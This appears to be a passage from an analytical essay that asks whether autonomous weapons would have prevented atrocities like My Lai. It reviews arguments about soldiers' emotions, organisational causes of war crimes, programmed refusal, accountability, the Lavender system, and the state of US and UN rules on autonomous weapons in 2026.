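The two sides imagine robots in different jobs. Robots in place of Calley's riflemen might have prevented the killing at the ditch. A robot in place of Thompson, with the same riflemen on the ground, would not have intervened in the massacre or helped the people in the bunker. Since Arkin wants robots to work alongside soldiers, an army that followed his advice could have either arrangement.

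### Real soldiers and ideal machines

Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to harmful emotions. He makes three arguments about compassion towards civilians. First, most modern killing is done at a distance, by bombardiers or missile crews who never see a face. Second, compassion cannot prevent mistakes, and by one estimate misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Third, anyone who counts the civilians whom compassion saves must also count those whom soldiers murder. Heller cites a monitoring project that listed 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and infers that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them.

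The last inference is weak. Nobody knows how common refusals are compared with massacres, because massacres leave bodies and lead to investigations, while an order that soldiers ignore may leave no trace. Many of those responsible for mass killings would also not want to buy a weapon designed to comply with the law. Their crimes count against humans in general, but replacing a law-abiding army's soldiers with machines would not prevent those crimes.

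Heller is more persuasive about the difficulty of improving soldiers. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), Sharkey called for spending on ethical training, monitoring and accountability instead of technological "hopeware". Heller replies with research on people under stress. Army Rangers and Navy SEALs did worse on mental tests after simulated combat than people do when drunk. In another experiment, anxious police officers shot surrendering suspects about one time in five. Teaching people about their biases rarely helped, and telling them they would have to answer for their decisions helped only somewhat.

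These studies concern errors of judgement made in a hurry. The soldiers at the ditch had time, and they could see whom they were shooting. C Company had also been poorly instructed in the laws of war, so its conduct is not evidence that good instruction fails.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answered that critics do not think soldiers are mostly good. They argued that the laws of war were made for flawed human beings, who can at least understand what killing means. They turned Heller's complaint around and accused him of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. Some of his evidence for machine vision came from companies selling it, including a claim of nearly 95% certainty in a promotional video for a system that looks for concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Such figures are weak evidence of how machine vision would perform on a battlefield,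 where people hide, visibility is poor and the enemy tries to deceive the sensors.

Schwarz and Renic also doubt that removing emotion makes killing more restrained. In an earlier article, *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), they argued that autonomous weapons turn killing into a systematic process, which encourages the people running it to value their targets less.

Heller (2025) replied in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that his argument does not require a perfect machine. He argues that an army should use an autonomous weapon only where it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation, and that the state wanting to use it must prove this. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon in some air and sea combat, but wrote that in close fighting in dense cities it may take decades or never happen. My Lai was a village,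 but soldiers there also met civilians at close range and in their homes, so his defence of autonomous weapons gives little support to the claim that a machine available soon would have done better there.

Both sides have little data. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) found no systematic comparison of how well soldiers and machines obey the laws of war, and sketched how researchers might make one. Heller says he will join the campaign for a ban if machines prove unable to outperform soldiers.

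Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law more closely than soldiers, but they still object to them. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters without obliging them to, and they worry that a machine might use this permission every time. They regard the freedom to hold back as part of human dignity. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, criticises arguments of this kind, which credit fighters with moral rights that the laws of war don't contain. Whoever is right, the dispute is about sparing lawful targets, so it gives no reason to prefer soldiers at My Lai, where the law required them to spare the villagers.

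### Machines that refuse orders

Refusal is easier to build than mercy because a rule can produce it without any feeling. Heller argues that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it has identified as a civilian, whatever its commander orders. A soldier given such an order might refuse or obey. In Arkin's survey, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. Arkin took this to mean that they might value a robot's ethical conduct above human control of it. His own design gives the robot a weaker right to refuse, because two people acting together can force an attack that its governor has blocked.

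Programmed refusal also depends on the robot's information. A robot relying on a false briefing may classify a villager as a fighter, and it would then fail to identify an order to shoot that villager as unlawful. A useful test would therefore give a robot an unlawful order together with misleading intelligence and measure how often it still held fire.

A machine that identifies people correctly has an advantage over a group of soldiers. Suppose ten soldiers are guarding captives when an order comes to shoot them, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million, and one willing man with an automatic rifle may be enough to kill everyone. Ten robots with the same software and the same view would probably all make the same decision. If they had a 90% chance of recognising the captives and could not be overruled, the captives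 would survive about nine times in ten. Real soldiers influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the example shows how a few refusals can fail to save anyone.

The same uniformity makes robots more useful to a tyrant. If a ruler sends 10,000 soldiers against crowds across a country and the same 30% refuse, he loses the use of about 3,000 of them and has to worry that the refusal will spread. If he controls the software of 10,000 robots, he can remove the rule and lose none. Arkin's safeguards restrain an operator or a field commander, but not a government that orders robots built without an ethical governor, so they do not answer Human Rights Watch's warning about rulers. Arkin's respondents also seem to have been uneasy about this kind of use, since they found crowd control the least acceptable of the roles the survey offered for robots.

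## Whether atrocities come from organisations rather than emotions

Replacing soldiers with machines prevents atrocities only if the soldiers are the source of the problem. James Dawes, a human rights scholar who has studied war criminals of the Second World War, argued in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* (2022) that atrocities generally come from the system around a soldier, meaning the training, orders and information, and that an army's machines are products of the same system. He wrote the paper for Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. He also argued that autonomous weapons would increase the harm people can do, including people with bad intentions, and that a weapon built to attack people by category repeats the dehumanisation that comes before atrocity.

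### Ordinary perpetrators

Dawes relies on decades of research by people who looked for a criminal personality and found none. The best-known case study is Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), a history of Reserve Police Battalion 101, which had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The others killed about 1,500 people that day, although Browning estimated that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to shoot found some way to stop. He attributed much of the men's participation to conformity, because a man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades.

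Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and disagreed. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) he argued that the men killed because they shared a German antisemitism so extreme that they thought the killing was right. He distrusted their testimony to prosecutors in the 1960s because they had good reason to hide their hatred. Many historians found his explanation too simple, but the doubts about the testimony are justified, and they make any account of the men's motives uncertain.

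This research does not directly contradict Arkin, because perpetrators with ordinary personalities can still act from anger or fear. But the battalion shows that men can commit mass murder without having fought or lost friends in battle. Browning distinguished massacres by soldiers embittered by their losses from killing that a government orders as policy, and he classed the battalion's crimes as policy. My Lai had something of both, because C Company was grieving and its officers had told the men that everyone in the village would be the enemy.

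Part of the organisational explanation could even support Arkin's argument. C Company had received poor instruction in the laws of war, and it had learned from earlier crimes that nobody would punish it. Engineers could load the same rules into every robot, and a robot would not learn from its commander's indifference that it could break them. But its orders and intelligence would still come from the same officers. Dawes warns that prejudice can also enter through data, citing Google software that labelled Black people as gorillas and an Amazon hiring algorithm that marked down women. Weapons software that learns from military data could absorb an army's assumptions in the same way.

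### Crimes committed on orders

At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, some supporters argued that robots, unlike soldiers, would never commit rape. The political scientist Charli Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that they were treating rape as something soldiers do on impulse, although governments and commanders have often ordered it. Her examples include Japan's "comfort women", whom the Japanese military enslaved during the Second World War, and the West Pakistani army's mass rapes in what became Bangladesh. In Bosnia, she wrote, commanders threatened men with castration and death if they refused to rape. The International Criminal Court's definition of rape includes penetration with an object, so a ruler could have a machine built to commit it.

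Carpenter also cited data from Dara Cohen, then at Harvard, on 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009. Sixty-seven of them included reports of rape by state forces, and 85% of those conflicts included reports of rape in detention. These figures don't show whether anyone had ordered the rapes. Elisabeth Wood, another political scientist, has argued that much wartime rape is a practice that commanders tolerate but do not order, rather than isolated misconduct.

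The rapes by C Company fit Wood's description, because nobody ordered them and earlier rapes had gone unpunished. A robot designed to fire weapons would not have committed these crimes. Carpenter's reply therefore refutes the claim that robots would never rape, but not the claim that using robots would reduce rape by an army that forbids it.

Her wider point, which is harder to answer, is that many war crimes happen because soldiers obey a government that wants the crimes committed, and that a machine would be even less likely to disobey. Supporters of autonomous weapons usually compare them with soldiers whose government wants the law obeyed.

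### Attacking people by category

Dawes's argument about dehumanisation starts with distance. A soldier who faces someone has to notice whether that person is young, frightened or wounded. A drone operator sees an image on a screen, and the officer who launches an autonomous weapon may never see the victims. Dawes thinks such an officer will also feel less responsible, because allowing a death feels different from causing one. Standards may then slip in stages. His example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who argued that blockading cities made it easier to accept bombing them, which in turn made Hiroshima possible.

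My Lai fits poorly with the claim about distance, because soldiers there shot people from close enough to see who they were. But it supports what Dawes says about categories, because the officers had classified the inhabitants as Viet Cong or sympathisers before anyone saw them.

Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) adds the historical argument that some of the worst crimes in history were methodical, so a lack of anger does not guarantee restraint. Renic and Schwarz argue that systematic killing also weakens the moral agency of the people who carry it out, as they come to serve a process instead of making decisions. This history is a good answer to the view that calm killing is safe. It is weaker as a prediction about autonomous weapons in a law-abiding army, because the organisers of those crimes intended to kill civilians, and their methods did not give them that aim.

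Critics often cite Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza. Lavender provides information to people and does not fire, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists it among systems that draw inferences from data, for example to classify people.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew that about 10% of the system's choices were errors. They also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes on junior militants that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. If both the total and the error rate were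 right, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though these figures don't show how many of them the army attacked.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts examine each target independently and that the army does not strike when it expects excessive civilian harm. So both sides accept that Lavender exists and that intelligence staff use it, but they disagree about whether it labels people as militants, how carefully officers check its output, and how many civilian deaths the army permitted.

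One of Abraham's sources said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." The first remark fits Arkin's argument, and the second supports Renic and Schwarz. If the officers' account is accurate, the harm came mainly from the organisation's decisions, such as how long to spend on each name and how many bystanders a strike was allowed to kill. Grief may have influenced those decisions, but using software that feels no grief would not have changed them.

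### Fewer victims per operation, more operations

A weapon that commits fewer crimes or kills fewer civilians each time an army uses it may still produce more victims, if the army uses it more often. Suppose an army carries out 100 operations a year and each kills ten civilians, for a total of 1,000. Autonomous weapons halve the deaths per operation to five. But because the weapons are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, the army now carries out 300 operations, which kill 1,500 civilians. Harm per operation has halved, and total harm has risen by half:

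0.5 × 3 = 1.5

With harm per operation halved, the total falls only if the number of operations less than doubles.

The usual reply is that precise weapons can also replace cruder ones. Suppose that, without the new weapons, the army would have carried out 50 artillery bombardments that killed 20 civilians each, as well as its 100 original operations. It would then have killed 2,000 civilians in total, and 300 operations with the new weapons would reduce that by a quarter. Michael Schmitt, then a law professor at the US Naval War College, made a similar point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) when he warned that an early ban might deny commanders a less harmful way to attack.

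Some evidence suggests that AI increases the pace of attacks. According to Human Rights Watch, the British army said in 2025 that a prototype targeting system cut the time from detection to attack from hours or days to minutes. Senior US officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the speed and scale of the 2026 air campaign against Iran. This evidence does not settle the argument, because nobody knows how many of those attacks replaced cruder ones and how many would not otherwise have happened.

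Dawes points out that most civilian harm in war comes from mistakes and incidental damage, and only a small part comes from atrocities. This makes My Lai a poor guide to the total effect of autonomous weapons. But it also means that Arkin's argument about better sensors and more patience, which concerns mistakes, matters more than his argument about anger.

### Who could stand trial

A court could try Calley, but Human Rights Watch argued in *Making the Case* that there would often be nobody to try when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. A crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a machine has no state of mind. Its commander may not have ordered the particular killing, and its programmer may not have foreseen it.

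Command responsibility would be hard to apply to autonomous weapons. The doctrine makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. A robot cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, and its commander may not understand it well enough to predict what it will do, or may lose contact and be unable to stop it. Victims would also struggle to sue, because the US government is generally immune from such claims, and so are contractors who build a weapon to the government's specifications without misleading the government.

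Schmitt replied that people remain liable even when no one controls a particular attack. Anyone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them, and so is a superior who should have known about the programming and did nothing. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters into a place where they are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Arkin also wants responsibility to stay with people, and his design requires an operator to accept it before a mission and records who authorised the robot's use of force.

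The two sides agree about deliberate crimes. Human Rights Watch accepts that a commander who deploys a robot to kill civilians is guilty, so an officer who sent robots to shoot the people at the ditch would be as guilty as Calley. They disagree about cases where an officer sends out a tested weapon in good faith and it kills villagers because of a fault nobody could have foreseen. Schmitt's examples do not cover such cases. But soldiers who make reasonable mistakes usually escape punishment too, so the gap in accountability is not entirely new.

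A false briefing would make more difference. It might have excused C Company's first shots, but not the killing of captives whom the soldiers could see were women and children. If robots had done all the shooting on the same briefing, perhaps nobody would have known enough to be guilty of murder. But if the robots had recognised captives and spared them, there would have been far fewer murders, and the villagers would surely have preferred that to having someone to punish.

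My Lai also shows that legal responsibility may lead to very little punishment. Courts convicted only one soldier, a lieutenant. At Medina's court-martial, the judge told the jury that it could hold him responsible for his men's killings only if he had actually known about them. That is harder to prove than that he should have known, and the jury acquitted him. Critics of autonomous weapons should compare them with what courts do in practice about soldiers' crimes.

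### Robots as witnesses

Arkin also proposes that robots working alongside soldiers could record and report crimes by anyone on the battlefield. He thinks their presence alone might improve soldiers' behaviour. The 2006 survey in Iraq gives the idea some support, since fewer than half of the troops said they would report a member of their own unit.

The Army had witnesses at My Lai. Thompson reported the killing the same day, but his superiors failed to act. Haeberle kept his photographs of the victims to himself. A robot that sent its recordings only to the task force might have achieved no more than Thompson did, because Barker could have ignored or deleted them. Sending copies automatically to investigators outside the division would have made the cover-up much harder. It might also have deterred some of the killing if the soldiers had known about it.

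A small unarmed drone with a camera and a secure link could do the same job. An armed robot could in theory do more, by threatening soldiers who were about to kill civilians, as Thompson's crew did, but few armies would want a machine that aims at their own troops. The proposal is a good argument for independent recording but a weak one for autonomous weapons. An armed robot's recordings will also be evidence of its own mistakes, which gives the army another reason to keep them secret.

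### The rules in late 2026

The dispute about causes affects what governments should regulate. If anger is the main problem, it makes sense to allow autonomous weapons that have been tested and found to obey the law better than soldiers do. If organisations are the main problem, governments also need rules on orders, intelligence, testing and the investigation of crimes. Article 36 goes further and wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or that people cannot meaningfully control.

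American policy has put speed first. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy as a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, and to choose models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. A new board would be able to waive requirements not set by statute.

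Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy aimed to remove "blockers", including "responsible AI" and ethical considerations. Hegseth's own list of blockers includes testing and certification. This matters more for Arkin's argument, because without thorough testing nobody can know whether a weapon obeys the law better than soldiers do.

Human Rights Watch responded in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) that Hegseth's memo had "apparently removed" a requirement for human judgment. The requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy first issued in 2012, under which weapons must be designed to leave commanders and operators enough room to judge for themselves when to use force. The memo mentions neither the directive nor human judgment, so it does not expressly repeal anything. Human Rights Watch still has reason to worry, because the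 directive is a policy, not a statute, and the new board may be able to waive it. Hegseth also ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

Human Rights Watch was also responding to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let it use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Hegseth directed officials to designate the company a supply chain risk. Its competitor OpenAI then agreed to "any lawful use". That term would not permit another My Lai, which was plainly illegal, but it lets the government decide which less obvious uses are lawful.

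Congress could write firmer rules. A Senate panel approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but that does not make them law. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had received deadlines for working out the details.

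International talks produced no binding rules in 2026. In September a group of government experts finished its work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), called the group's text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but thought it understated the progress governments had made.

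The decision fell to a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that negotiations begin. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described how the text weakened over the last night. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the other phrase had gone.

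The final decision was to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, but the Secretary-General had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in 2026. Governments have not decided whether the agreement will be binding, and if it is, Russia or the United States could veto it. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, concluded that countries that want binding rules will have to negotiate them elsewhere.
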